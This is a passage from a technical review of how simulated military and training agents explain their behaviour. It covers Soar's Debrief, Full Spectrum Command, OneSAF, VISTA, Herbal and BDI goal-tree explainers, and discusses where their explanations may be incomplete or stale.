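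Answering from a stored chunk is fast, but the answer reports the outcome of an earlier experiment. If a programmer changed the pilot's tactics and kept the old chunks, Debrief could give reasons that the new pilot no longer acted on. Discarding the learned chunks whenever the pilot's rules change would prevent this. Canned text can go out of date in the same way.

### Asking about beliefs

The explanation of Employ-Weapons depends mostly on the pilot's earlier conclusions. A user who doubts one, such as "ROE was achieved" (ROE means rules of engagement), can select that statement and ask why the pilot believed it.

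Debrief searches backwards through its memory for the nearest earlier state in which the belief arose, and finds the operator that the pilot was then applying. It tries to rerun that operator. If the operator will not run until Debrief withdraws the belief, Debrief concludes that the operator produced it, since the pilot had no reason to draw a conclusion it already held. Otherwise, Debrief deletes the belief, runs the operator and checks whether the belief comes back. If it does, Johnson says the operator is "probably responsible", because something else in the rerun could have restored the belief.

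In the example, the operator is named ROE-Achieved. Debrief removes facts one at a time, as it does for actions, and reports that the pilot knew the bogey was hostile, had identified it electronically and had received confirmation from the E2C. A user who is still unsure can then ask about the identification.

Questions about beliefs are useful when the pilot has done the wrong thing. Suppose the E2C had made a mistake and the fighter had shot down a friendly aircraft. The explanation of the action would list only satisfied conditions, so the pilot would seem to have behaved perfectly. An investigator who traced the pilot's beliefs back to the E2C's confirmation could see that its tactics were sound but its information was wrong.

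Debrief's answers also help explain when the pilot acted, which earlier explanation programs had been able to ignore. The pilot started using its weapons just after it chose the intercept geometry, so that choice is a good explanation of why it started then. But Debrief presents the geometry as one factor among several. Johnson doesn't describe any step that identifies which condition became true last, so a user would have to work that out from the summary of events or by asking about each belief.

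### What the experiments could miss

Johnson admits two weaknesses. The first is that Debrief saved the state only after the pilot had selected an operator, and by then the operator might already have changed it. For example, if the operator selects a missile, the saved state may show a missile already selected. A pilot in that state has no reason to select one, so the rerun fails to reproduce the decision. Debrief would then recall the state from the previous event and look for a mixture of the two states in which the pilot would choose the operator. This should usually work, but the mixture is a guess, and the pilot may never have been in exactly that state. Employ-Weapons did not have this problem.

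Debrief's second weakness is that it can miss the reasons for decisions that depend on something being absent. For example, the pilot might fire only if no friendly aircraft is near the target. Soar's chunking could not always trace a result back through such a condition, so the chunk might leave it out. Debrief would then attribute the attack to the hostile bogey and the rules of engagement, without mentioning the absence of friendly aircraft. Removing attributes doesn't help either, since an absent fact can't be removed. Soar programmers got round this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown", which the experiment can remove, but this works only where a programmer has thought to do it.

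Soar still has this problem. According to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a page of its current manual, a chunk can include a test for a fact's absence if the test concerns the state above the subgoal. If the test concerns the subgoal's own state, Soar ignores it because it can't determine why a fact was never produced. Developers can make Soar reject chunks formed this way, but the setting is off by default because it would prevent some agents from learning anything.

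The same page describes another omission that could have affected Debrief, although Johnson doesn't discuss it. Chunks traditionally left out rules that only prefer one operator to another, on the theory that such rules speed up a search without affecting whether its result is correct. Suppose TacAir-Soar had a rule that preferred firing to flying closer when the target was within a certain distance. The chunk from the first rerun could omit the distance. When Debrief removed the distance from the state, the chunk would still match, so Debrief would wrongly conclude, without another rerun, that the distance was irrelevant. How often this happened would depend on how the programmers had divided the pilot's knowledge between rules that propose operators and rules that compare them. Like any test that changes one fact at a time, Debrief's could also miss a reason when a second reason was enough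 to produce the same decision.

Debrief also had no access to the reasons behind the tactics. Johnson criticises rule traces partly because they lack the rationale for a system's design, but Debrief didn't supply it either. It could report that the pilot waited for confirmation from the E2C and show what the pilot would have done without it. If a trainee asked why a fighter should wait for confirmation, Debrief could only cite the rules of engagement. The instructor would have to explain that radar can't always distinguish an enemy from a friend and that the consequences of a mistake are serious. XPLAIN could give such reasons. But Debrief needed neither XPLAIN's written principles nor a separate knowledge base like REX's, so it could explain tactics that nobody had yet set out in full.

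### Size and trials

Debrief had over 1,700 production rules in thirteen problem spaces, four of which worked out the reasons for actions and beliefs. The others took in questions, recalled events, produced the answers and controlled the process. A typical session added between 500 and 1,000 chunks. TacAir-Soar itself had about 1,700 rules in early 1995, so explaining the pilot's decisions may have taken about as much programming as flying the aircraft, unless that figure already includes Debrief.

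Debrief could describe or explain 66 types of event, using a vocabulary of 259 words and phrases. It covered a range of air-to-air fights in which one fighter faced one or two opponents. Johnson describes the method as independent of its subject and planned to add Debrief to REACT, an assistant for the people who operate NASA's Deep Space Network, which communicates with distant spacecraft. To apply Debrief to a new subject, a programmer would have to write a new description of the state, mark the explainable operators, and presumably add words and phrases for that subject.

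Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief while it was still in development. Johnson reports that they found its explanations extremely helpful for validating the simulated pilot, and that the explanations built confidence in it. The pilots often wanted to question statements in the explanations, so Johnson added questions about beliefs. Debrief's language was its weakest part, but this did not trouble the pilots much because they mainly wanted to know how TacAir-Soar reasoned.

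These trials were useful for improving Debrief, but they are weak evidence that it worked. Johnson gives no scores and doesn't report how many pilots took part, what they did, or whether Debrief helped them more than a plain log of the flight would have. The pilots could judge whether an explanation made tactical sense, but not whether the facts it listed had led to the decision, so an explanation that left out a condition could still have seemed good to them.

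For a sample of decisions, Johnson could have logged the rules that fired in flight, traced them back to the facts they used and compared those facts with Debrief's list. The method's design gives good reason to expect close agreement, but only a comparison like this would reveal the omissions above, and Johnson doesn't report one.

### From Debrief to Steve

Johnson's 1994 companion paper, *Agents that explain their own actions*, describes how Debrief presented its answers. Debrief combined sentences with diagrams of the aircraft's positions and took account of what it had already told the user. Soar also stored the results of this work as chunks, so Debrief became faster at phrasing its explanations as well as finding them.

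Debrief explained its decisions only after the flight, as Kocabas (2007) points out. The delay matters little to a fighter pilot, who has little time for questions in the air, but a student learning to operate a machine needs to hear the reason for a step while watching it. Johnson's next agent, Steve, was for such students. *Animated Agents for Procedural Training in Virtual Reality* (Rickel and Johnson, 1999) describes Steve as an animated figure that shares a three-dimensional mock-up of a workplace with the student. Steve can demonstrate a task, or watch the student try it and help when needed.

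Steve stands for Soar Training Expert for Virtual Environments. Its developers tested it on a variety of naval procedures, according to *Embodied Agents in Virtual Worlds*, and it could teach students to operate and maintain the gas turbine engines on ships, alone or as part of a team. *Intelligent Virtual Agents for Education and Training* describes it demonstrating procedures aboard a simulated US Navy ship while explaining its objectives and actions aloud. A student who hears the objective first doesn't have to ask about it afterwards. This commentary explains what the agent is trying to do, whereas Debrief's experiments could also show what the agent would have done in a different situation.

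### Soar's later memory and its *explain* command

Debrief's programmers had to build its memory of past events out of chunks because Soar had nothing else to build it from. *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2008) describes eight major versions of Soar between 1982 and 2007, all of which stored long-term knowledge only as production rules. Nuxoll and Laird (2007), in *Extending Cognitive Architecture with Episodic Memory*, then added a separate memory for past experiences to the architecture itself, so programmers don't have to build one for each agent.

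A general episodic memory would seem to make a system like Debrief much easier to build. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Intelligent Agents with Episodic Memory*, Nuxoll (2007) lists twelve abilities that such a memory could support, including reviewing past actions to explain them to others. Nuxoll argues that one general memory is more efficient than a special mechanism for each ability, and Debrief's memory was one of these special mechanisms. Nuxoll tested some of the abilities in two simple game worlds, where agents used their memories to predict the results of their actions and to find supplies that were out of sight, but did not test explaining behaviour.

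Debrief started from a particular event and recovered the state that went with it. In Soar's newer episodic memory, according to the manual page *Episodic Memory*, a rule can instead build a cue, a partial description of a situation, and Soar searches for a past episode that matches it. Several episodes may match a cue equally well, which is fine for an agent checking how similar fights turned out. To explain a decision, though, the agent needs the exact moment the user asked about, so the cue would have to be specific enough to match only that moment.

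Rebuilding Debrief with this memory and chunking would raise another problem. The current Soar manual warns that if an agent recalls an episode directly into a subgoal, chunking treats the recalled facts as belonging to that subgoal and leaves them out of the new rule's conditions. This would have been a serious problem for Debrief, because the recalled facts were the whole content of the explanation. Johnson avoided it by placing the recalled state in the level above the rerun, so that its facts became the chunk's conditions. The manual recommends the same arrangement.

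Present-day Soar agents can also choose between operators partly at random. A rerun of such a choice could come out differently even with every fact unchanged, and Debrief couldn't distinguish this from the effect of removing an attribute. Soar doesn't save a chunk when the problem-solving behind it involved a random choice, because the rule would describe a regularity that doesn't exist. An explainer based on reruns would have to repeat each test many times and compare how often the agent chose each operator.

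Chunking has otherwise improved in ways that would have helped Debrief. Older versions of Soar wrote rules that tested for the exact values present when the agent learned them. In the manual's example, an arithmetic agent learned 1,263 such rules under Soar 9.4 but needed only 8 rules, all more general, under Soar 9.6. With more general chunks, an explainer should need fewer reruns. However, Soar now leaves chunking off by default, and Debrief could not work without it.

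Soar's developers have since built their own explanation command, *explain*, which shows a developer how Soar learned a particular rule rather than why an agent acted as it did. In the manual's example, a robot arm has learned a rule for moving its gripper above a block. The command shows that the rule summarises five earlier rule firings, and the developer can step back through them one at a time. For each condition, it shows which earlier rule supplied the fact and whether the fact came from the state above the subgoal. A page of statistics shows whether the learning involved a test for absence within the subgoal, a kind of test that Johnson had found chunking could miss.

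The developer can therefore read what Debrief had to discover by experiment. The command reads a record that Soar made while learning, so its explanation should be faithful, but it explains why a rule exists and not why the agent acted. If a pilot had used a learned rule to fire a missile, the command could show where the rule came from. The developer would still need a record of the flight to know that the pilot had used the rule and what it had believed about its target.

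## Question menus and outside explainers in military simulations, 2002 to 2009

Most military simulations did not run on Soar, so their developers could not use Debrief, which depended on chunking. From 2002, several teams gave simulated soldiers and pilots a simpler way to answer questions. The teams logged what the agents did, offered users a menu of questions, and produced answers by inserting log entries into ready-made sentences.

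### Full Spectrum Command

Full Spectrum Command was a computer game that trained US Army captains to command an infantry company. The Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California built it with a game developer, Quicksilver Software, and Army instructors began using early versions in the summer of 2002. Its developers describe it in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). They called its question-answering feature Explainable AI, and *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) credits them with coining the term.

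The player commands about 120 soldiers, in three to five platoons, against insurgents in a copy of the Army's training village at Fort Benning in Georgia. Before the mission, the player gives each platoon a task for each phase. During the mission, the player sees only what is visible from the captain's position on the ground, which is sometimes far from the fighting. The player then goes through an after-action review, the military practice of going back over an exercise to establish what happened and why, and can replay the mission from any angle and stop it at any point.

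When a player orders a platoon to clear a building, the software sends one squad to secure the perimeter and the rest of the platoon to assault the building. It splits the assault into floors and the floors into rooms, assigns each room to a four-soldier fire team, and works out where each soldier should stand. Separate, faster code makes soldiers return fire or take cover. The player sees only the resulting movements. Van Lent and colleagues worried that players would think their orders had no effect, or would blame the software for failures that their own orders had caused.

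The log recorded five kinds of event: a shot, a new unit, a change to a unit, a new task, and a change in a task's status. Each record of a new task identified the unit that had the task and the larger task it belonged to. In simplified form, the records for one platoon might look like this:

```
task 14   clear building      2nd platoon   active
task 15   secure perimeter    1st squad     active    (part of task 14)
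task 16   assault building    2nd squad     waiting   (part of task 14)
```

A mission lasted half an hour to two hours and produced thousands or tens of thousands of records. The system used these to mark important moments on a timeline, such as deaths, injuries and a unit's first contact with the enemy. When the player paused the replay and clicked on a friendly soldier, a menu offered five questions about that soldier's platoon.

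| Question | What the answer contained |
|---|---|
| What is the platoon's mission? | The task and its main steps |
| What is the platoon's mission status? | Whether the task and each step were active, waiting or complete |
| How is the platoon task organized? | The squads, with the number of soldiers in each |
| How many soldiers are in the platoon? | The total, and how many of them were dead or wounded |
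| What is the platoon's ammo status? | Green, red or black for each type of weapon, depending on how much ammunition the platoon had used |

Players could ask only the five questions on a fixed menu, so the system could answer everything they asked. Because the answers came straight from the log, they were probably accurate. But none of the questions was about why the platoon did something, and unlike Debrief, the system could not rerun a decision to find out.

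The log did contain enough information to answer one kind of "why" question. Each task record pointed to a larger task, so the system could have explained that 1st squad was standing outside to secure the perimeter, and that it was securing the perimeter because the platoon had orders to clear the building. SHRDLU had answered questions this way, by moving up its list of goals. Early versions of Full Spectrum Command included questions and explanations about squads and fire teams, but the developers removed them.

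### Why the developers removed the squad explanations

Van Lent and colleagues give two reasons. One was to keep the player's attention on the platoons, the units a company commander directs. The other was that the explanations had revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The developers had generally followed doctrine when they wrote the rules for splitting up tasks, but they were short of time and the experts they consulted could not always agree on what it meant. Van Lent and colleagues say that nobody would notice the differences by watching the soldiers.

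One can argue for removing the explanations, since a captain who asked a squad to explain itself might have learned an incorrect drill, and captains do not run individual squads. But the incorrect drill stayed in the game, and watching the simulated soldiers would not have revealed the problem. Anyone checking whether the soldiers behaved correctly would have wanted the explanations that the developers removed.

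Fixing the behaviour would have been harder than shortening the menu. Van Lent and colleagues say the software's internal behaviours were difficult to modify, which became especially clear when they tried to adapt the game to the doctrine of Singapore's armed forces. The people who had written the behaviour also decided which questions players could ask about it. An outside inspector would need to see the log, or at least know which questions the developers had withdrawn.

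The remaining explanations also lacked reasons. A player could learn that securing the perimeter came before the assault, but not why. The software followed set steps and did not represent the danger of attacking a building while enemies could still come and go. Van Lent and colleagues considered adding a written reason to every task, but thought this unwieldy because developers would have to rewrite the reason whenever they changed a task. They preferred an approach like XPLAIN's, in which a planning program would work out the behaviour from the basic principles of infantry combat, but they had not built it.

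The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003 by surveying soldiers who had used it in the captains' course. 88% of them rated its realism as excellent or adequate, 60% thought it had high training value, and 18% thought it had little or none. The evaluation was not designed to test the explanations, and the published results did not mention them. The soldiers also ranked the behaviour of their own simulated troops as the most important area of realism, so they were probably watching it closely. But their approval is weak evidence that the squads followed doctrine, because the departures from it were not visible in the squads' movements.

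### Why did the soldier throw a grenade?

The institute then built a second explanation system, which could work with more than one simulator. Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues reported in *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring* (2005) that they had connected it to Full Spectrum Command and to the OneSAF Objective System, a larger Army simulation that was still in development. They list eighteen questions that it could answer for one simulator or the other, and again none was a "why" question.

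The main example is a fire team clearing a room. The soldiers line up outside, one of them throws in a grenade, and the team enters after it explodes. The grenade is meant to suppress enemy fire, but OneSAF stored only the order of the steps, so the explanation system could not explain why the soldier threw it or identify other ways to suppress enemy fire. If the simulator had stored that goal, along with the preconditions and effects of each action, the system could have searched for other actions with the same effect.

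Some decisions were even less accessible to the explanation system. OneSAF used ordinary Java code to choose which soldiers entered the room first, and the system could not interpret that code. Other code made a soldier fire whenever it perceived an enemy, had ammunition and had permission under the rules of engagement, whatever its current task. If that task had nothing to do with shooting, an explanation that cited it would be wrong.

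A log can also mislead when it follows the program too closely. In one extract from Full Spectrum Command's log, the program creates a task and then updates it four times to fill in the details, all within two thousandths of a second. If the explanation system had read these entries literally, it would have reported that the soldier kept changing its mind. The system could then have had trouble distinguishing these updates from real indecision, which a soldier might show later in the mission.

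OneSAF had the opposite problem, because it did not record which task each unit was doing. The researchers noted by hand when each phase of the mission began and ended, and combined these times with the user's original plan. As they point out, if events departed from the plan, for example because the enemy forced a unit to withdraw, the system would wrongly report the task the unit was supposed to be doing.

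*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, includes a sample conversation from the same period that shows the limits of such answers. The user moves to 4 minutes 16 seconds into the exercise and selects an enemy soldier named Gligoric, who reports that he is withdrawing. Asked about his health at the same moment, Gligoric reports that he has been killed in action. Withdrawing was presumably his last task and was still in the database. The user then goes back to 2:32 and asks Private Evans, on the other side, what he is shooting at. Evans describes an entity about 125 metres from a door. The user has to work out whether that was Gligoric, and cannot ask why Evans fired.

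Gomboc and colleagues recommended that simulators record the conditions that triggered each reaction and the subgoal that each planned action served. They warned that adding this capability to a finished simulator would require extensive revision.

### Three ways to import an agent's behaviour

Core and colleagues continued working on the same system and wanted it to explain the motives behind actions. They identified three cases for how it could do this, depending on how the simulator stored its agents' behaviour.

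Some simulators use a planner, which needs an explicit list of goals and of each action's preconditions and effects. The explanation system can import this list automatically, and import it again when developers change the behaviour, so the explanations stay accurate with little effort.

Other simulators use if-then rules, and a person has to label the parts of each rule before importing it. A rule for firing a weapon might check that the soldier has ammunition, that no friendly soldier is in the line of fire, and that the rule has not already run. Having ammunition is a precondition of shooting, a friendly soldier in the way is a reason to abort, and the last check is internal bookkeeping that doesn't belong in an explanation. The software can't distinguish these roles without the labels.

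Procedures like the grenade drill are the hardest case. Someone has to write a separate description of the behaviour for the explanation system, and an expert has to supply the missing goals, preconditions and effects. This works with any simulator, but developers must make every change in both the behaviour and the description. If they forget to update the description, the explanations no longer match what the agents do. Labels on rules are less likely to go out of date because they are next to the code, but Core and colleagues warn that developers may still not update them.

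Whether a system imports an agent's actual rules or uses a description written by hand affects whether its explanations can reveal mistakes. Core and colleagues imagine a simulated rifleman that fails to check its rules of engagement before it fires. An observer who can only watch must wait until the rifleman shoots at something it shouldn't. Asking about any one shot and seeing whether the rules of engagement come up in the answer would be much quicker. That works if the system imports the rifleman's actual rules. But an expert who writes the description by hand knows that riflemen check their rules of engagement and may well include the check. The explanation would then mention a check that the rifleman never made, and the observer would conclude that nothing was wrong.

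### The virtual doctor

Core and colleagues tried their approach on Virtual Humans, a simulation that taught negotiation. The student plays an Army captain who must persuade a doctor, Perez, to move a clinic away from an area where the Army plans to fight. In their sample session, Perez asks whether there is going to be an attack, the captain says yes, and Perez ends the conversation. During the review, the student can question Perez about any moment in the session.

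The simulation stored the doctor's physical actions, such as treating patients, with their preconditions and effects. The researchers expected to import these automatically, but they first had to fix bugs in the stored actions. They do not describe the bugs. Importing the actions could have exposed errors that were hard to notice in normal use. For example, if no stored action could bring supplies to the clinic, the doctor might still have behaved normally in most sessions but would have been unable to answer a question about how to obtain supplies.

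This part of the system can give the kind of reason missing from the grenade drill. The student can ask what the doctor needs to run the clinic, and the answer includes supplies, safe patients and neutrality. When the student asks what could change the doctor's neutrality, the answers include the Americans moving the clinic. The student can work out from this that hiring local people for the move might be better.

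The doctor's attitudes came from hundreds of Soar rules, and the researchers had time to cover only those about trust. In these rules, trust depended on how well the doctor felt he knew the captain and whether he thought the captain was truthful and shared his goals. The researchers linked rules to English sentences they had written, such as "the negotiation failed because you lost the trust of the doctor", instead of running experiments on the rules as Debrief had done.

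In the sample session, the student asks why the negotiation failed and learns that the doctor no longer trusted the captain. Further questions reveal that the doctor's sense of shared goals had weakened because the captain was committing to something the doctor did not want. The simulation's log recorded the loss of trust, but the stated reason is less reliable because it is canned text that could go out of date if a developer changed the rule. Core and colleagues planned to test the system with the Army Research Institute but report no trials with students.

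### VISTA, an explainer outside the agent

In 2006 the company Soar Technology returned to Debrief's original subject, the simulated pilots of TacAir-Soar. In *Explaining Agent Behavior*, Taylor, Knudsen and Holt describe adding explanations to VISTA, a toolkit that displays an agent's goals and perceptions on a screen. They had studied Debrief and decided against having the pilot explain itself. They accepted that Debrief benefited from direct access to the pilot's reasoning, but objected that it worked with only one kind of agent and slowed that agent down.

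Following the model of REX, they built a separate program, the explanation agent, which received a record of the pilot's behaviour and reconstructed the situation to answer questions about it. The pilot could fly without the extra work of explaining, and in principle they could connect the same explainer to other kinds of agents. They acknowledged that the explainer was now a step removed from the pilot's internal reasoning.

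The explainer drew on four sources besides the record of the flight. The first held facts about air combat, such as the range of each missile. The second described the pilot's design, including its goals, their preconditions and the designers' reasons for organising them as they did. The other two covered what was on the user's screen and how to present an explanation. The researchers thought the record alone was not enough because it did not contain the rationale for choosing a goal.

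When a user clicked on an aircraft or a goal, the display offered relevant questions. Some were about facts, such as an enemy's altitude. For a goal, the explainer gave its purpose, the preconditions that had led the pilot to pursue it, and the alternatives, with the reasons the pilot was not pursuing them. Unlike Debrief, VISTA could offer alternatives for any goal without running an experiment to find them.

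*Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a page on the website of the agent programming language GOAL, points out that an agent with an outside explainer is not really explaining itself, and that the explainer's knowledge may duplicate what the agent already contains. The duplication is the more serious problem because it brings back the double maintenance that Johnson had criticised in REX.

### Twelve people looking for errors

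Taylor and colleagues tested whether VISTA's explanations helped people check a pilot's behaviour. Theirs is the only study in this group of systems that compared people with and without explanations. They recruited six software testers and six knowledge engineers, who had programmed agents for air combat. No subject experts, such as real pilots, were available.

Three testers and three engineers, chosen at random, used the full display. The other six used a reduced display with roughly the information people normally had when checking simulated pilots. This display showed the aircraft's positions, speeds, headings, weapons and routes, and let users move backwards and forwards through the flight. The full display added the pilot's goals, the explanations, the enemy's range and bearing, and the mission's milestones.

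All twelve participants first read a description of how a pilot should intercept an enemy aircraft. They then watched recordings of three flights in random order. The pilot flew one mission correctly, chose the wrong missile in another, and in the third began the intercept earlier than its rules of engagement allowed. The researchers used recordings because the simulation rarely ran the same way twice. Participants answered questions about whether the pilot had behaved correctly, both while using the display and after all three flights.

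The researchers describe the results without giving scores. Participants did well overall, and most could answer correctly when the pilot's reasoning was evident from its flying. Those with the full display described the pilot's reasoning better, gave more accurate times and distances, and were more consistent from one flight to another. Most of them were also much more consistent at detecting errors. The testers did about as well as the engineers, which the researchers attributed to the simplicity of the task and the participants' similar backgrounds.

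These results favour the explanations, but the evidence is weak. Only six people used each display. The full display also gave the enemy's range and the mission's milestones, which could account for the better times and distances even if nobody read an explanation. People are also likely to describe a pilot's goals better when the goals are on the screen. The error-detection result matters most to anyone checking an agent, but without counts it is impossible to say how many errors the explanations helped people find.

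Taylor and colleagues also noticed that the pilot sometimes did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reasons, so the mistake was subtle or invisible in its flying.

An outside explainer is weakest on errors like these. Suppose a bug makes the pilot start an intercept before it has met one of the preconditions in its design. If VISTA compared those preconditions with the pilot's recorded perceptions, it could show that one was missing. If it only listed them as the reasons for the intercept, it would describe how the pilot should have reasoned instead of how it did. Taylor and colleagues do not explain which VISTA did. Debrief reran the pilot's own rules, so it would have been less likely to report a condition that the pilot had ignored.

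### What users asked

Developers had mostly guessed which questions people would want to ask. VISTA's designers drew partly on a 2002 study in which experts and novices used an earlier version of their display, the Situation Awareness Panel. *An architectural overlay*, a 2006 report by Ritter and Haynes to the US Office of Naval Research, describes a reanalysis of those users' questions. According to the reanalysis, users needed better descriptions of the agent's procedural knowledge (its knowledge of how to do things), and there were many small parts to explain.

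Haynes, Cohen and Ritter (2009), in *Designs for explaining intelligent agents*, used a study of users' questions to produce reusable designs for other developers. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents* summarises their three types of explanation. Ontological explanations answer "what" questions, such as what an object is or how it relates to something else. Mechanistic explanations give the causes and consequences of events. Operational explanations cover the goals behind an action and the means of achieving them.

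According to the same summary, most of the example user questions given by Haynes and colleagues were about how to interpret and use the virtual environment, and few were about the agents' behaviour. This is a problem for research on self-explanation, since an agent may know nothing about the screen on which it appears. It also makes the factual menu of Full Spectrum Command seem more sensible, because a player who can't tell how many soldiers are left may not be ready to ask about tactics. Haynes and colleagues nonetheless suggest that users of intelligent agents may need to know how an agent works more than how to use it. The kind of user probably matters a great deal, because new users have to learn the display before they can notice that an agent has done something odd.

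"Why not" questions were especially hard to answer. To explain why an agent did not do something, Haynes and colleagues say, a system needs information about why its designers rejected the alternatives, which agents don't usually contain. They demonstrated their designs in Herbal, a programming language that encourages developers to record this information. In Herbal, a developer builds an agent out of large components, such as states and operators, and can describe the purpose of each one. Herbal then generates the Soar rules and copies the descriptions into them as comments.

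Van Lent and colleagues had thought that writing out reasons was too much work, but Herbal's developers hoped to offset that work by making the programming itself faster. Ritter and Haynes estimate that people could write agents three to seven times as fast in Herbal as in Soar, though their evidence came from small agents of 10 to 100 rules, and they had not run a formal study. Unlike XPLAIN's principles, Herbal's descriptions do not affect what the agent does, so they can go out of date like any canned text.

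## BDI agents that explain from their goal trees, 2009 to 2012

OneSAF could not explain why a soldier threw a grenade, because it stored the steps of the drill without the goal behind them. A BDI agent uses its goals to choose its actions, so its program must already contain them. From 2009, a team in the Netherlands used this to build simulated firefighters and other characters for training games. The characters explained their behaviour by citing the goals and beliefs that had produced it.

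### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who wrote in the 1980s about how people decide what to do. As de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan summarise his account in *BDI Agent Architectures*, a person first deliberates, choosing what to bring about from desires that may conflict, and then works out how to do it, often by adopting a ready-made plan. Bratman argued that the resulting intention has its own role and is not just a combination of beliefs and desires. For example, someone may want both to go to a concert and to have dinner with friends on the same evening. Once she intends to go to the concert, she stops comparing the two, looks for a ticket and turns down the dinner, even if she wants the dinner as much as before.

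Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* (1995) turned this idea into a software design. One of its examples is a program that decides the order in which aircraft land. The program needs beliefs because it can't sense everything at once and receives wind readings only from some aircraft at some times. It needs desires because it has several objectives, such as landing two particular flights a minute apart and keeping the runway busy, and may not be able to meet them all.

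The need for intentions is less obvious. A program that followed decision theory would recalculate the best landing order whenever anything changed, but the aircraft would keep moving while it calculated. A conventional program would carry out its first choice to the end, even if the weather had made that choice useless. Rao and Georgeff instead had the program store its chosen course of action as an intention and reconsider it only when something important changed. In OASIS, a system then on trial at Sydney airport, the agent that set the landing order kept to it until all the aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer arrive on time, so a change in the wind did not make it start again if every aircraft could still make its slot.

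Commitment makes the agent's actions harder to explain, because the agent may act for a reason based on beliefs it no longer holds. If a controller asked why one flight was landing before another, the correct answer might refer to wind that had since dropped.

Rao and Georgeff store an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions as separate pieces of data because this helps when the system has to communicate with people, and because they expected it to make the software easier to build, maintain and verify. They acknowledge that a programmer could specify an agent in these terms without storing them separately, but every explanation method in this section depends on the separate storage.

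### One turn of the reasoning cycle

BDI agents in practical use usually choose from a library of plans written by programmers. Each plan has a trigger (the goal or event that makes it relevant), a condition (what the agent must believe before using it) and a body (the steps).

Suppose a simulated firefighter reaches a house, sees smoke and hears burning. These perceptions go into a queue of events, and the agent updates its beliefs to include a fire. It then searches its library for plans with a matching trigger and rules out any whose conditions its beliefs don't meet. It commits to one of the remaining plans, which becomes an intention, and carries out the next step before starting the cycle again.

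A step can be an action or a subgoal. A subgoal becomes a new event. The agent chooses a plan for that event and places it on top of the plan that contains the subgoal. An intention is therefore a stack of plans, much like the list of operators that a Soar pilot has selected at any moment. In Rao and Georgeff's version of the cycle, the agent also drops goals it has achieved or now believes are impossible.

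The firefighter's designers used 2APL, a programming language for BDI agents. One of its plans looks roughly like this:

```
put out the fire  <-  fire and no water  |  use foam; update belief (no fire)
```

This line means: "If my goal is to put out the fire, and I believe that there is a fire and no water, I will use foam and then record that the fire is out." The goal on the left and the beliefs in the middle provide most of an explanation. The line also contains a possible mistake, because the agent concludes that the fire is out without looking. If the foam didn't work, the firefighter would leave and accurately explain that it believed the fire was out.

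### The firefighter's goal tree

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer made explanation part of the agent's design. They were building virtual colleagues and opponents for people in training. If a virtual firefighter ignores an order without explaining why, the trainee who gave it can't tell whether the firefighter misunderstood or refused, and so doesn't know whether to speak more clearly next time or give a safer order.

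The team arranged each agent's goals, plans and actions in a goal tree, which breaks a main goal down until only actions remain. Simplified, the firefighter's tree is:

```
handle the incident
    save the victim              if there is a victim
        go to the house
        carry the victim away
    put out the fire             if there is a fire
        use water                if water is available
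            go to the house
            put water on the fire
        use foam                 if no water is available
```

The agent works down the tree to decide what to do. It adopts the goals whose conditions match its beliefs and uses stored preferences to settle conflicts between goals. If it believes there is a fire and water is available, it goes to the house and starts spraying. If it then sees a victim, it stops, because it considers people more urgent than buildings.

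To explain an action, the agent works up the tree. Starting from "use foam", it collects the goals and beliefs on the way to the top. The full explanation is that it wants to handle incidents and believes there is a fire, so it wants to put the fire out, and it is using foam because there is no water. The team did not need experiments like Debrief's, and they criticised Debrief for using them to infer an agent's beliefs when it could have read them.

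In a larger tree, a full answer would be far too long, so the team added a filter that removes whatever the listener presumably knows. Everyone at the scene knows that firefighters handle incidents, so the agent leaves that out. If the fire is visible, the agent can leave that out too and say only "I use foam because there is no water."

The filter depends on a guess about the listener. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents* calls this one of the biggest challenges for such software, since an agent must model what each user knows to fill the gaps without repeating the rest. The filter could also hide mistakes from someone checking the agent. The firefighter infers a fire from smoke and sounds. If the smoke came from something else, the filter might remove the mistaken belief that there was a fire as too obvious to mention.

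The action "go to the house" appears in the tree twice, so a listener who hears only that the firefighter went to the house can't tell whether it meant to fight the fire or fetch the victim. For such actions, the explainer follows both branches up the tree until they meet. Here they meet at "handle the incident", where the agent had to choose between the two goals. The explainer reports the beliefs that decided this choice: there is a victim, and saving a victim comes before putting out a fire.

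This rule is useful because it picks the one decision the listener couldn't work out from the action. However, as with the sweeping robot's two reasons for docking, the explainer also needs a record of what the agent believed at the time.

### Languages that hid half the reasoning

The team concluded that a self-explaining agent must meet four requirements. It must represent its goals and beliefs explicitly, so that an explanation can refer to them. It must also make available how it gets from those goals and beliefs to actions, including its priorities and the order of its actions. It needs introspection, or access to its own states and processes. It also needs a memory of those states and processes, because people may ask about an action long after it has finished.

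None of the programming languages the team considered fully met these requirements. Some represented goals and beliefs explicitly but left the priorities implicit. Suppose that firefighters normally save a victim before fighting the fire, but fight the fire first if there is a risk of explosion, because an explosion could create many more victims. In a language like 2APL, a programmer could write:

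```
handle the incident  <-  risk of explosion  |  put out the fire
handle the incident  <-  victim             |  save the victim
handle the incident  <-  fire               |  put out the fire
```

The interpreter, the software that runs the program, tries the rules from top to bottom and uses the first that fits. If there is a victim and a risk of explosion, the agent correctly fights the fire first. But if the programmer moved the first rule to the bottom, the agent would save the victim first, even though the rules themselves would be unchanged. The priority exists only in the order of the lines. An explainer could cite the risk of explosion, but it couldn't use the rules to explain that this risk outranks a victim, which a trainee horrified by the agent's choice would want to know. MYCIN had the same weakness, since the order of its questions depended on rule numbers.

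Ordinary if-then-else code has the opposite problem. A programmer can write "if there is no risk of explosion, save the victim first", which makes the priority explicit, but the code doesn't identify "save the victim" as a goal or "risk of explosion" as a belief. In either style, the programmer has to add the missing information so that the agent can explain its actions.

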